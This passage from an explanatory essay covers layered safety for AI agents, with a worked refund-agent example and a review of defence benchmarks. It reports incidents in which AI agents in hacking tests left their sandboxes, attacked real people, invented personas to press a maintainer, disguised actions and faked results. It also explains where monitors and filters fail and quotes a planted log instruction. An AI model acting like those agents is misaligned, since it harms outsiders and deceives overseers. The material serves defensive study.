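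Finally, OpenAI tried its automatic reviewer of tool calls on recordings from the incident, and reports that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording. This depends on the records not being misleading. In about 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised its actions, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. Both statements may be true, since an unaltered log can still contain misleading information.

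A simpler argument for keeping some protection on during a test is that testers have to remove the filters against hacking to measure hacking ability, but they don't have to let an agent leave the test unnoticed. A monitor that stops a run only when traffic goes beyond the practice network doesn't affect the score of an agent that stays inside it. In OpenAI's replay, its newer monitors raised the alarm more than a day before the breach, which supports this argument better than the claim about release filters does.

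### Deliberate internet access at AISI

AISI gave its agents open internet access, so they didn't need to find a way to reach it. A human attacker would have that access, and the agents needed it to download tools. The developers' filters were also off, as is usual in such tests. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of one hacking challenge, in which seven models tried to solve two versions of a simulated network. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the test against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

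In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that this depended on human vigilance.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. The team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. But the unsanctioned actions had begun on 25 July. Nobody had built a monitor to watch this test as it ran, and AISI thinks one could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner.

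| Layer | Absent | Present but ineffective | Working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | A reliable check that each task was correctly specified and solvable | None reported | None reported |
| Enforcement | Limits on internet use; release filters; an instruction to leave outsiders alone | Some of GitHub's own restrictions | The maintainer's refusal; the sandbox around AISI's other systems, which no agent tried to break |
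| Monitoring | A live monitor built for the test | None reported | The general security alert of 28 July, and containment within an hour |

AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable with earlier models, and admits that it did not revisit this quickly enough. It also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, because this had not seemed necessary for models with safety training. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task without doing so.

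A rehearsal might have revealed some of this. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). If it had overstepped at the same rate in a rehearsal with an imitation internet, 13 runs would have given a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. That figure is rough because the 43 runs weren't independent. Some of AISI's agents reused accounts and material that an earlier agent had left behind. A model may also behave differently when the people it contacts are imitations.

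Later experiments tested whether Mythos 5 knew what it was doing. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that, in simulated copies of the test, the model often reasoned on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other providers showed similar but less prominent results.

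The two investigations had different results on whether clear information stops the model. In Anthropic's re-runs of its own incident, unambiguous evidence stopped it. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that in AISI's experiments, stating plainly that the target was a real person outside the test did not make attacks less frequent. Both results may hold, since the set-ups differed. Testers therefore have little reason to rely on an accurate prompt as the only protection.

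### Changes to the test environments

All three bodies now try to prevent a single failure from turning a test into an attack. Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It moved its riskiest internal tests to stronger sandboxes and added its live blocking monitor. It also searched recent internal tests and found other sandbox faults that models had used, none of which had led to a break-in elsewhere. After the October disclosures, it cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

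Outside organisations that test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced filters must now follow a set of practices. By default the sandbox connects only to the model, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation. The tester also asks the model to try to escape, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and checks that each challenge has a solution. Prompts should give boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), because a factual claim about the environment can be false, as it was with Irregular. A monitor that has been given the limits of the exercise should watch each run and end it if the agent crosses them.

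Anthropic acknowledges that some tests may still need the internet. In those cases, it will work with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of bounds.

OpenAI's changes address failures in both the sandbox and the response. Risky code must run in a virtual machine, with one set of network controls around the sandbox and a separate set around the whole computing cluster. The company had monitored agents' reasoning mainly in internal programming work. It is now extending that monitoring and aims to cover every workload in which a model has tools.

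The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This reverses the default from June, when the on-call staff had to decide whether there was enough reason to stop the run. OpenAI is also building tools to stop every test of a given kind at once, and to end a test if nobody answers the page.

In the September training case, isolation failed again, but the monitors raised an alert within minutes instead of weeks. This is an early sign that the changes help, though it is only one case and the timing comes from OpenAI.

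In August, AISI decided to require a justification for internet access in each test, instead of allowing it by default in its simulated networks. It planned finer controls on where agents can connect, a live monitor that can block actions, and more checks that tasks are solvable. By October, AISI (2026) reported extensive work on security, sandboxing and monitoring. Its stated principle is that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

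These measures make tests less realistic. An agent without internet access can't download a tool that a human attacker would use, so the test may understate what the model could do. AISI hopes that finer network controls will preserve most of the realism. A list of permitted sites would let an agent fetch common tools, though testers would also need to check what the agent can send to those sites.

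### What outsiders have checked

The METR investigation is the most detailed outside review of any of these incidents. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the reviewers write that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

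The review supports OpenAI's account of what the agents did, but it did not audit the layers. It did not cover the earlier training incidents, the later activity in OpenAI's own systems, or the company's investigation and planned repairs. The reviewers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. They also had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

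OpenAI describes the agents as looking online for solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Hiding the answers would help against agents looking for answers, but agents with impossible tasks were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them. Removing the impossible tasks would remove much of that incentive.

METR and Redwood also reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring in a pilot between 21 July and 11 August and found several weaknesses, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified the fixes. Only a broad summary of their 61-page report is public, and OpenAI had the right to redact it.

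Anthropic has since offered METR wider terms. Six METR employees have access to Anthropic's internal systems comparable to that of its own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They may publish on incidents and safety practices without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Under a separate agreement, METR is investigating all four of Anthropic's hacking incidents, including the one from January, which Anthropic has studied only briefly.

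METR runs its own tests, so it faces the same risk. In August, METR (2026) wrote that an initial scan had found no evidence of its agents hacking third parties. Anthropic's first scan missed an incident, so METR's initial result is only mildly reassuring. METR has also documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants companies to track such cases systematically. It also wants independent researchers with access to the models and their training data to lead or review investigations of the worst cases.

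## How much protection a missing layer costs

In the laboratories' hacking tests, a single failed barrier was enough because there was so little other protection. The refund agent example gives a rough estimate of how much protection each layer adds when the others are in place. The shop's numbers are all invented, so the results show how layers combine but can't predict what a real shop would lose.

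### Small errors that repeat

The agent handles N = 333 tasks a day, or 10,000 a month. Suppose that without any protection it would take a harmful action, such as a second $40 refund, in p = 1% of them. Testing and the repairs that follow it leave 20% of this behaviour in the agent, a miss rate of m_T = 0.2. The gate lets through 10% of the harmful calls that remain, so m_E = 0.1. The number of harmful actions per day is then

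λ = N × p × m_T × m_E = 333 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.1 ≈ 0.067

or about one every 15 days. An absent layer misses everything, so its miss rate is 1.

Monitoring enters the calculation separately because it works after the first harmful action. If D is the detection delay in days, the expected number of harmful actions from the first until the stop is

1 + λD

The 1 is the action from which D is measured, and λD is the average number of actions that follow it. With the nightly check, D is about 1. Without it, suppose the shop learns of the problem only when its accountant closes the quarter, so D is 90.

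| Missing layer | Harmful actions per day | Detection delay | Harmful actions until the stop | Cost at $40 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.067 | 1 day | 1.07 | $43 |
| Testing | 0.33 | 1 day | 1.33 | $53 |
| Enforcement | 0.67 | 1 day | 1.67 | $67 |
| Monitoring | 0.067 | 90 days | 7 | $280 |
| All three | 3.3 | 90 days | 301 | $12,000 |

The last row is much worse because the effects of the missing layers multiply. Harmful actions happen 50 times as often without testing and enforcement, and they continue 90 times as long without monitoring.

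Monitoring looks like the most valuable layer here, but that depends heavily on the 90 days. If customers complained and the shop found out in ten days anyway, losing monitoring would cost the same as losing enforcement. (Overpaid customers rarely complain, so 90 days is plausible for this fault.)

The table also covers only one episode, so it understates the protection that testing and enforcement provide. An agent with several separate faults will go through several episodes, and they will come sooner if either layer is missing. Without enforcement, for example, the first harmful action comes after a day and a half on average instead of 15 days.

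The formula assumes that whoever learns of the problem stops the agent immediately and permanently. At OpenAI, 23 days passed between the June alert and containment, so a realistic D has to include response time. Even a prompt response may be incomplete, and harm can then resume after everyone thinks the incident is over. *HarnessRisk* (2026), a set of safety tests for agent software, found that agents may identify contaminated stored material during recovery but still fail to remove unsafe access tokens, skills or policies.

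### One irreversible act

Now suppose the harmful action is deleting the order database, and that an unprotected agent would do this once in 100,000 tasks. At 10,000 tasks a month, the expected number of deletions is 0.1 a month before any protection. The chance of at least one in a month is

1 − e^(−0.1 × m_T × m_E)

| Missing layer | Chance in a month | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Neither testing nor enforcement | 0.2% | 2.4% |
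| Testing | 1% | 11% |
| Enforcement | 2% | 21% |
| Both testing and enforcement | 10% | 70% |

Monitoring changes none of these figures because it comes too late to stop the first deletion. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds. An alert can shorten the outage, but it can prevent the loss only if something else delays when the deletion takes effect, as Railway now does for 48 hours.

Although these chances are small, going without enforcement adds about $3,600 a month in expected losses if losing the database would cost the shop $200,000. That is far more than the double refunds cost while the nightly check is running. The average also doesn't show how bad the worst case is, since a small shop might survive many $40 mistakes but close after one deletion.

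The table probably overstates how much testing helps. A miss rate of 0.2 may be reasonable for a fault that appears once in 100 tasks, but 300 ordinary tests have only a 0.3% chance of triggering one that appears once in 100,000. The miss rate for this rarer fault is 0.997, so the monthly chance of a deletion is about 1% with or without testing. Testers can do better only if they think of the situation that leads to a deletion and recreate it.

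### When losing one layer weakens another

Both tables multiply the miss rates as if each layer worked equally well without the others. That is unlikely for the refund agent, because the shop would have to write the gate's rules without test results.

Suppose untested rules miss 30% of harmful calls instead of 10%. This triples the gate's miss rate, so losing testing multiplies λ by 15 instead of 5. The expected number of harmful actions until the stop rises from 1.33 to 2, and the monthly chance of deleting the database rises from 1% to 3%. Losing testing is now worse than losing enforcement, which gave a 2% chance of deletion.

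Losing monitoring has a similar but slower effect. Suppose that after a year without corrections from live use, the miss rates have drifted to 0.3 for testing and 0.2 for enforcement. Harmful actions then happen three times as often, and 19 occur before the stop instead of 7.

### Common-cause failure

Even when every layer is present, a single cause can defeat several at once. Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, and the beta-factor model is a simple way to estimate its effect.

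Take two layers that each miss a share m of harmful actions. Assume that a share β of each layer's misses has a cause that defeats both. These shared misses occur with probability βm. Each layer's other misses, (1 − β)m, are independent, so they coincide with probability ((1 − β)m)². The chance that a harmful action gets past both layers is therefore

βm + ((1 − β)m)²

With m = 0.1 and β = 0.2, the two layers let through 0.02 + 0.0064, or 2.6%, compared with 1% if they were independent. With β = 0.5 they let through 5.3%, and with β = 1 they let through 10%, so the second layer adds no protection.

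Adding a third layer that is vulnerable to the same shared cause only lowers 2.6% to 2.1%, whereas a third independent layer would lower 1% to 0.1%. Adding more layers can't get the shop below βm (2% here) unless one of them resists the shared cause.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this reasoning to techniques for making AI systems safe. It concludes that a technique is disproportionately valuable if its failures overlap little with those of the others. Researchers should therefore often prefer it to a technique that fails less often but in the same cases. For example, under the beta-factor formula, if the shop adds a second layer that misses 10% of harmful actions and shares half its misses with the first, 5.3% get through. If the second layer instead misses 30%, but its misses are independent of the first layer's, 3% get through.

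Two layers can fail for the same reason, most obviously when both use the same model. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) warn in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that an input that fools one model will also fool a judge from the same provider. They add that filters can share a blind spot for a language, so a Telugu message in Latin script may pass both the input and output checks.

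Shared credentials are another. If the agent can access a key that both opens the payment service and allows changes to the gate's record, anyone who gets that key can bypass enforcement and erase the evidence that monitoring needs.

A false assumption can defeat every layer that relies on it. The shop's tests, gate and nightly check all relied on the assumption that each purchase has one order number, so the refunds for the exchanged lamp passed all three, and β was 1 for that fault. The laboratories' belief that their test machines were isolated had a similar effect, because it made other protections seem unnecessary.

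Averaging an input filter's miss rate across different attack routes can conceal this problem. Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate it with a model that, like the shop's, uses invented detection rates. In it, hostile instructions typed by a user get past the language model alone 40% of the time, and past the model combined with an input filter and an output filter 6% of the time. When the instructions arrive in a retrieved document, the same three layers let through 42%, because the instructions rarely reach the input filter.

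### How often language models make the same mistakes

Many gates and monitors use a language model as a reviewer, so their protection depends partly on how much models' errors overlap. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. For 349 models on a second set of questions, most with ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

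Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points after the researchers controlled for accuracy and other features. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies. Using a reviewer model from a different company therefore removes some of the overlap, but probably not most of it.

The researchers then used one model to grade another. The grader accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overestimated weaker models. A reviewer of tool calls could likewise approve an agent's mistake because it would have made the same one.

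These agreement rates leave out every question that only one model got wrong, so they aren't values of β. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a measure closer to β. Of the cases in which at least one of two models is wrong, it measures the share in which both give the same wrong answer.

Forecasts provide another comparison. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3. If two reviewers each miss a share m of harmful calls and their misses have correlation r, both miss a share m² + r × m(1 − m). With m = 0.1, that is about 8% when r = 0.77 and 3% when r = 0.2. A second model would therefore catch few of the harmful calls the first model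 missed, while a second person would catch most of those the first person missed. This is only a rough guide, since errors in forecasts may be more alike than errors in approving payments.

Taking a vote among several models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time and could outvote those that were right.

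A gate could instead block a call whenever any reviewer objects. This would stop a harmful call that only one reviewer caught, but it would also block more harmless calls. Fifteen reviewers that each wrongly stop 2% of harmless calls would together stop up to 26% of them if their false alarms were independent.

All of these studies tested models on questions, not on reviewing an agent's actions. They still support the advice in *AGENTWARD* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a design for protecting agents, to build layers that use different evidence and intervene in different ways. The shop's payment gate works well with a model-based reviewer because it looks up order numbers without using a language model.

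### Experiments that switch protections off

The shop's miss rates are invented, but researchers have measured how much particular protections help. They run the same attacks with and without a protection, or remove the parts of a defence one at a time.

*HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison. It tested nine security settings in six programming agents, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, all running the same model. The researchers added misleading or malicious material, such as poisoned tool descriptions, to 23 legitimate programming tasks. Over 2,500 runs, a program checked separately whether the agent had finished the task and whether the attack had worked.

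Letting the agent act without asking for approval raised the success rate of attacks from 29.2% to 95.6%. Cutting off the network lowered the attack success rate from 57.1% to 0.8%, but also reduced task success by 24.5 percentage points. A read-only mode lowered the attack success rate from 8.3% to 0.8% and reduced task success by 34 points. Blocking a list of dangerous commands also reduced the harm from attacks, and task success rose slightly. About half of the protections the researchers could confirm across 40 products are off by default.

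Other experiments remove parts of a single defence. *AgentVisor* (2026) checks each proposed tool call in several ways. Without the check that a call suits the agent's function, direct attacks succeeded 38.95% of the time. Attacks hidden in untrusted material succeeded 13.33% of the time without the check for calls prompted by such material, and 8.89% without the check for altered details. The checks therefore stop partly different attacks, so they can't be ranked by a single figure.

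*AgentSys* (2026) keeps untrusted tool results out of the main agent's memory, and adds a validator for tool calls and a sanitiser for text. With the validator and sanitiser removed, isolation alone cut the attack success rate from 30.66% to 2.19% on AgentDojo, a standard set of attack tests. *LlamaFirewall* (2025) combines a small classifier that scans for hostile instructions with a larger model that checks whether the agent has strayed from the user's goal. On AgentDojo, the pair cut the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.75%, while task success fell from 47.7% to 42.7%.

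*HarnessSafe* (2026) studied attacks that persist in an agent's stored files or memory and take effect later. The attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time, and 1.8% of the time when the researchers cleaned the stored material before the agent used it again. Of these experiments, this is the closest to a test of monitoring, but the result applies to monitoring only if somebody notices the contamination in time.

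Dividing the success rate with a protection by the rate without it gives a measured counterpart to the miss rates in the shop's model.

| Protection | Attack success without it | With it | Miss rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before actions | 95.6% | 29.2% | 0.31 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 0.01 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 0.10 | Zhu and colleagues |
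| Memory isolation alone | 30.66% | 2.19% | 0.07 | *AgentSys* |
| Classifier and goal check together | 17.6% | 1.75% | 0.10 | *LlamaFirewall* |
| Cleaning stored material | 25.8% | 1.8% | 0.07 | *HarnessSafe* |

The shop's 0.1 for enforcement is in line with these figures. But the figures come from attacks prepared in advance, and an attacker who adapts would probably do better. The figures for *AgentSys* and *LlamaFirewall* are also developers' results for their own defences.

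Short tests also make a defence look stronger than it is. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) attacked models that had been given secrets to keep. With one defence that relied on instructions to the model, secrets leaked in 0.4% of attacks over 25 rounds and in 3.8% over 277 rounds.

The same experiments compared a filter on the model's output with several layers that depended on the model's behaviour. The output filter alone stopped every leak in 15,000 attacks. The other layers still leaked when used together, but the worst leak scored only 0.10 for severity, compared with 0.9 or more when each layer was used alone.

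### What removing a layer can fail to measure

A layer's measured benefit depends on which other layers are running. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested every combination of three layers in a system that answers questions from building regulations. The layer that removed poisoned passages from the search results improved the system's score by 0.435 when it worked alone, but by only 0.148 when a later layer also checked the answers, because both layers were catching the same passages. Someone deciding whether to drop the search layer needs the figure measured with the other layers their system has.

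A later layer can also seem useless because an earlier one has already stopped the attacks. *MutMem* (2026) protects an agent's memory in several steps. Without protection, the system selected poisoned entries for 94 of 100 targets, and the first step removed all of those entries. The final step was never used, so the experiment didn't test whether it would work if the first step failed.

The measured effect of switching off a layer depends on how the system handles the inputs that layer would have judged. In *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) studied their own gateway, which screens text for attacks before it can lead to a tool call. A classifier in the gateway judges borderline inputs. When the researchers switched it off and allowed those inputs, 674 of 25,000 decisions changed. When they left the inputs unresolved, which usually meant blocking them, 135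 changed. When they used the gateway's own procedure for a missing classifier, only 12 changed.

They then left the classifier in place but replaced its verdicts with a constant answer, first "malicious" and then "benign". This showed that its verdicts could affect at most 152 inputs, all of them attacks. The gateway blocked almost every other borderline input regardless of the verdict. Putting a much better classifier in the same position therefore changed only 16 decisions. Putting that better classifier at an earlier stage changed 1,015 decisions and improved the results.

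This matters beyond one gateway, because in 16 of the 19 layered defences the researchers reviewed, the parts were measured by removing or isolating them. One of the 19 is *SafeHarness* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which has four layers and cut successful attacks by about 42% on average. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found in its code that one model-based check runs only after a text pattern has flagged the input. The check can rewrite the text that reaches the agent, but it can't change the flag.

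If the 42% is a proportional fall, 58% of the attacks still succeeded. Four equal and independent layers would produce that result if each missed 87% of attacks, so the number of layers is a poor guide to the strength of a defence.

### Perrow, Leveson and the case against adding layers

Critics of layering also argue that extra protections can cause accidents. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems where parts interact in unexpected ways and people have little time to intervene. A new safety device adds parts that can interact in new ways. One of his examples is the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit, where some fuel melted in 1966 after a metal plate that the builders had added for safety came loose and blocked the coolant.

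Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to the Swiss cheese picture itself. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that many accidents happen without any component failing. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because its software treated the jolt of the unfolding legs as a landing and shut down the engines. The legs and the software both worked as specified. The refunds for the exchanged lamp were similar, since the agent and the gate both followed the shop's rule.

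Leveson also disputes the idea that holes line up by chance. When gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, several of the plant's safety systems were out of service. If they had failed independently, this would have been an extraordinary coincidence. Leveson attributes it to pressures on the whole plant, including cost-cutting. Likewise, a budget cut at the shop could end the test updates and the nightly check in the same month, making it a common cause in the beta-factor model.

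Some evidence suggests that one protection can weaken another in AI systems. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş placed the same strong classifier at two stages of their gateway. With the classifier at the earlier stage only, the gateway caught 81.31% of attacks. With the classifier at both stages, the gateway caught 75.94%, fewer than the original gateway's 80.67%. The first copy's scores made the gateway more likely to accept a "benign" verdict from the second, which was often wrong. In *When the Manual Lies* (2026), adding a guard model made attacks through tool descriptions more successful against one of the two models tested. The paper suggests that the guard's instructions may have interfered with the model's own refusals, but does not establish the cause.

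More layers also block more legitimate work. If three reviewers each wrongly and independently block 2% of harmless requests, together they will block 588 of the shop's 10,000 harmless requests a month.

Perrow's argument is strongest against complicated layers, such as a second model that reads the agent's reasoning and influences what happens next. It is weaker against a gate that looks up one order number, because the gate has few ways to interact with anything else. His theory even supports some protections, such as holding refunds for a day. The delay gives the shop time to intervene, and lack of time is one of the two conditions he thought made accidents inevitable.

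Leveson's objections are harder to answer by adding more layers. She treats safety as a problem of control, in which people set limits, enforce them and use feedback to check whether the limits still fit. This is a reason to connect testing, enforcement and monitoring properly, but not to leave any of them out.

The experiments also show that a second layer can matter a great deal. In one case in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (2026), the model went along with the attack every time, but the surrounding software blocked every harmful action. Some attacks need several steps to succeed, so a defender has several chances to stop them. In *HarnessSafe*, the attacker's material had to enter storage, stay there and be triggered later. Preventing the material from persisting, cleaning it and withholding the trigger each reduced successful attacks by at least 90%.

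A developer can test whether layers hinder each other. Two checks can be on or off in four combinations, and three in eight, so the developer can run the same hostile tasks against every combination and see whether adding a check lets more attacks through.

The same tests can estimate the chance that the holes line up, which the Swiss cheese picture doesn't quantify. Suppose the shop runs 1,000 hostile tasks, and the gate and a reviewer each miss 100 when working alone. If their misses were independent, about 10 attacks would get past both. If 26 get past both, β is about 0.2. This estimate covers only the shared causes that the testers thought to include. If the testers also assumed that every purchase has one order number, none of the 1,000 tasks would contain an exchanged lamp, and the true β would be higher than measured.

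## Finding a missing layer and limiting the damage until it is built

The developers left the exchanged lamp out of the shop's hostile tasks because they wrote the tasks around the rules they already had. They can find this kind of omission more easily if they start from the harm instead.

### A table of harms and protections

The shop lists the outcomes it wants to avoid and writes next to each one what should prevent it, stop it or reveal it. An outcome passes if at least two layers cover it and at least one of them works outside the agent's own process (the running program that sends text to the model and acts on its replies). Instructions in the prompt don't count as an outside layer.

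Suppose the shop has its forced-timeout tests, the rule of one refund per order, the nightly check for orders with two payments, and staff who read a sample of the agent's emails each week.

| Harmful outcome | Testing (prevents) | Enforcement (stops) | Monitoring (reveals) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent refunds an order twice after a timeout | Forced timeouts | Gate holds the second payment | Nightly check | Pass |
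| Agent refunds one purchase under two order numbers | None | None | None | Fail |
| Agent refunds the wrong customer | Orders with similar names | None | None | Fail |
| Agent promises money the shop doesn't owe | Tests of replies | None | Weekly sample of emails | Pass |
| Agent deletes the order database | None | Read-only access to orders | Alert when orders disappear | Pass |

The second row is there only because someone asked how a customer could get back more than they had paid. A shop that copied its rows from its rules would have written only the first.

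The last row passes too easily, because the alert comes after the database has been deleted. For harm that nobody can undo, the shop should count only the layers that act before the harm happens. The row then fails until the shop adds another protection, such as a 48-hour delay on deletions, like Railway's.

Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, applies the two-layer rule to agents that manage Kubernetes, software for running programs across many machines. The framework maps ten threats to seven technical layers and an eighth layer for human approval and budgets. At least two layers address each threat, and at least one main control for each threat is outside the agent's process.

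In one example, an attacker writes a line in a program's log telling any agent that reads it to shut down the checkout service. A first agent, which can't change anything, reads the log and passes a summary to a second agent that plans the work. If the second agent still asks to shut down the service, a gateway that checks every tool call refuses the request. If the gateway is misconfigured, Kubernetes rejects the request. The refusals also raise an alert.

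Some rows in this framework pass but are still weak. The gateway appears in nine of the ten rows, so a fault in it would weaken nearly all of them. Tampered tools, poisoned memory and agents that impersonate one another each have only one main control, and for two of these threats it is the gateway. The detection layer covers neither poisoned memory nor impersonation. Pre-deployment testing is not one of the layers. The table records one author's judgement, and no measurements support the framework yet.

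A team can use research surveys to find rows it would otherwise forget. Chu sorted 116 papers into a grid of 28 cells. The grid covers seven parts of an agent system, from the underlying model to governance, and four timescales on which an attack can work: at once, later in the same session, in a future session, or through slow drift or a hidden trigger. Seven cells had no published defence.

By Chu's count, three of those seven cells contain documented attacks. Two cover drift or hidden triggers, one in tools and one in groups of cooperating agents, and the third covers installed software that does harm in a later session. The true number is probably at least four, because Chu also counts six papers on drift or hidden triggers in the model itself, and that cell has no defence either.

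One person did all the sorting, and the survey counted only published defences, so a company may have a private defence for a cell that the survey left empty. Some of the defences in the filled cells may also be untested. The shop could still use the timescales to ask how long after its cause each harm might appear. For example, the second refund for the exchanged lamp came a week after the first.

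### Rehearsing the loss of a layer

The coverage table records what the shop believes about its protections. To check those beliefs, the shop can plant a known fault in a safe copy of the system, switch off one layer, and see which other layer catches the fault and how soon. Podala Narasimha proposes a version called bypass testing, in which a team disables the earlier checks and confirms that a later one prevents the harm on its own. Nobody has yet run bypass testing on the framework.

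*NRT-Bench* (2026) provides a test bed for such experiments. It simulates a control room in which language models act as the operators and an attacker tries to mislead them. Researchers can switch ten protective layers on or off, although some depend on others. Each layer logs what it allowed, changed or blocked, and why. Runs start from normal operation or from one of three accidents of increasing severity.

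The test bed also has a safety adviser with four levels of authority. The adviser can be absent, give advice only, veto an action unless the operator overrides the veto with a written reason, or veto an action outright. The range is useful because a layer can be present and still lack the power to act. At OpenAI in June, for example, people investigated an alert and the run continued.

For the first row of its table, the shop could run the rehearsal like this.

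1. Build a copy of the system with invented customers and an imitation payment service, and confirm that it can't reach the real one.
2. Install a version of the agent that repeats payments after a timeout, and make 20 payments time out during the day. This stands in for a failure of testing.
3. Run the same day four times: with everything on, without the nightly check, without the gate, and without either.
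4. Record how many second payments go out, what gives the first sign of trouble, and when someone switches off the payment tool.

The results might look like this.

| Switched off | Second payments sent | First sign | Payment tool off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 | Gate, at once | Not needed |
| Nightly check | 0 of 20 | Gate, at once | Not needed |
| Gate | 20 of 20 | Nightly check, after 17 hours | After 23.5 hours |
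| Both | 20 of 20 | None | Still on after a week |

In the third run, the check raised its alert at 2 a.m. and the manager read it at 8.30. The shop could avoid that six-and-a-half-hour delay by having the alert switch off the payment tool automatically, which is probably easier than building a better check. The developers should also run their ordinary tests on the faulty agent. If it passes, the entry under "Testing" in the coverage table is wrong.

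Twenty timeouts are enough to test a gate that looks up order numbers, but too few for a reviewer that is itself a language model, which could catch all 20 and still miss up to about 14% of such payments. The team must also decide what happens to the calls that the missing layer would have checked, since published experiments show that this choice can change the result by a large multiple. The manager shouldn't know the date of the rehearsal, because someone waiting for an alert will respond faster than usual.

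The rehearsal should include stopping the agent. Podala Narasimha recommends a single practised action that cancels the agent's credentials, ends its sessions, cuts off its network and shuts it down. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that OpenAI has built a "Control Room" that can halt further model output from research work within 35 seconds of a stop order. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams don't each have to build their own switch. A 35-second stop can limit a repeated error, but it would have come too late for the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds.

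Past failures are useful for rehearsals. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. The model failed in ways the pre-deployment tests had not covered, so the company paused access and built new tests and a monitor that follows whole sessions. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged the misses to be of low severity. As with the Hugging Face replay, the result is weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle new failures.

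### Temporary substitutes

Building the missing layer may take months, and the agent may already be in use. Until then, the shop can limit the damage by restricting what the agent does.

An untested agent should have read-only access or need a person's approval for each change. Podala Narasimha divides tools into those that read, those that propose a change and those that make one. Under this scheme, an agent in production may read and propose freely, but a person must approve each change, and the agent may not delete anything. The untested refund agent could draft refunds for staff to pay. At two minutes each, 10,000 refunds a month would take 333 hours, or about two full-time jobs, so the shop could do this only for a while or for a fraction of its requests.

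An agent with read-only access to customers' addresses can still leak them if it can send emails. Podala Narasimha cites the programmer Simon Willison, who popularised the idea that serious harm usually needs a combination of untrusted text, access to private data or powerful actions, and a way to communicate with the outside or change something. An attacker can do less if any one of the three is missing. The untested agent must read customers' messages and orders, so the shop should take away its email tool.

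If enforcement is missing, the shop should remove the agent's credentials for anything that can't be undone. Here that means payments and emails, so the agent can only read orders and write drafts. A less drastic option is to give the agent a separate payment account with $500 in it, which staff top up by hand, so that the payment service enforces the limit. Removing a key doesn't help if the agent can find another, as the PocketOS agent did, so the shop also has to search everything the agent can read and replace any keys there.

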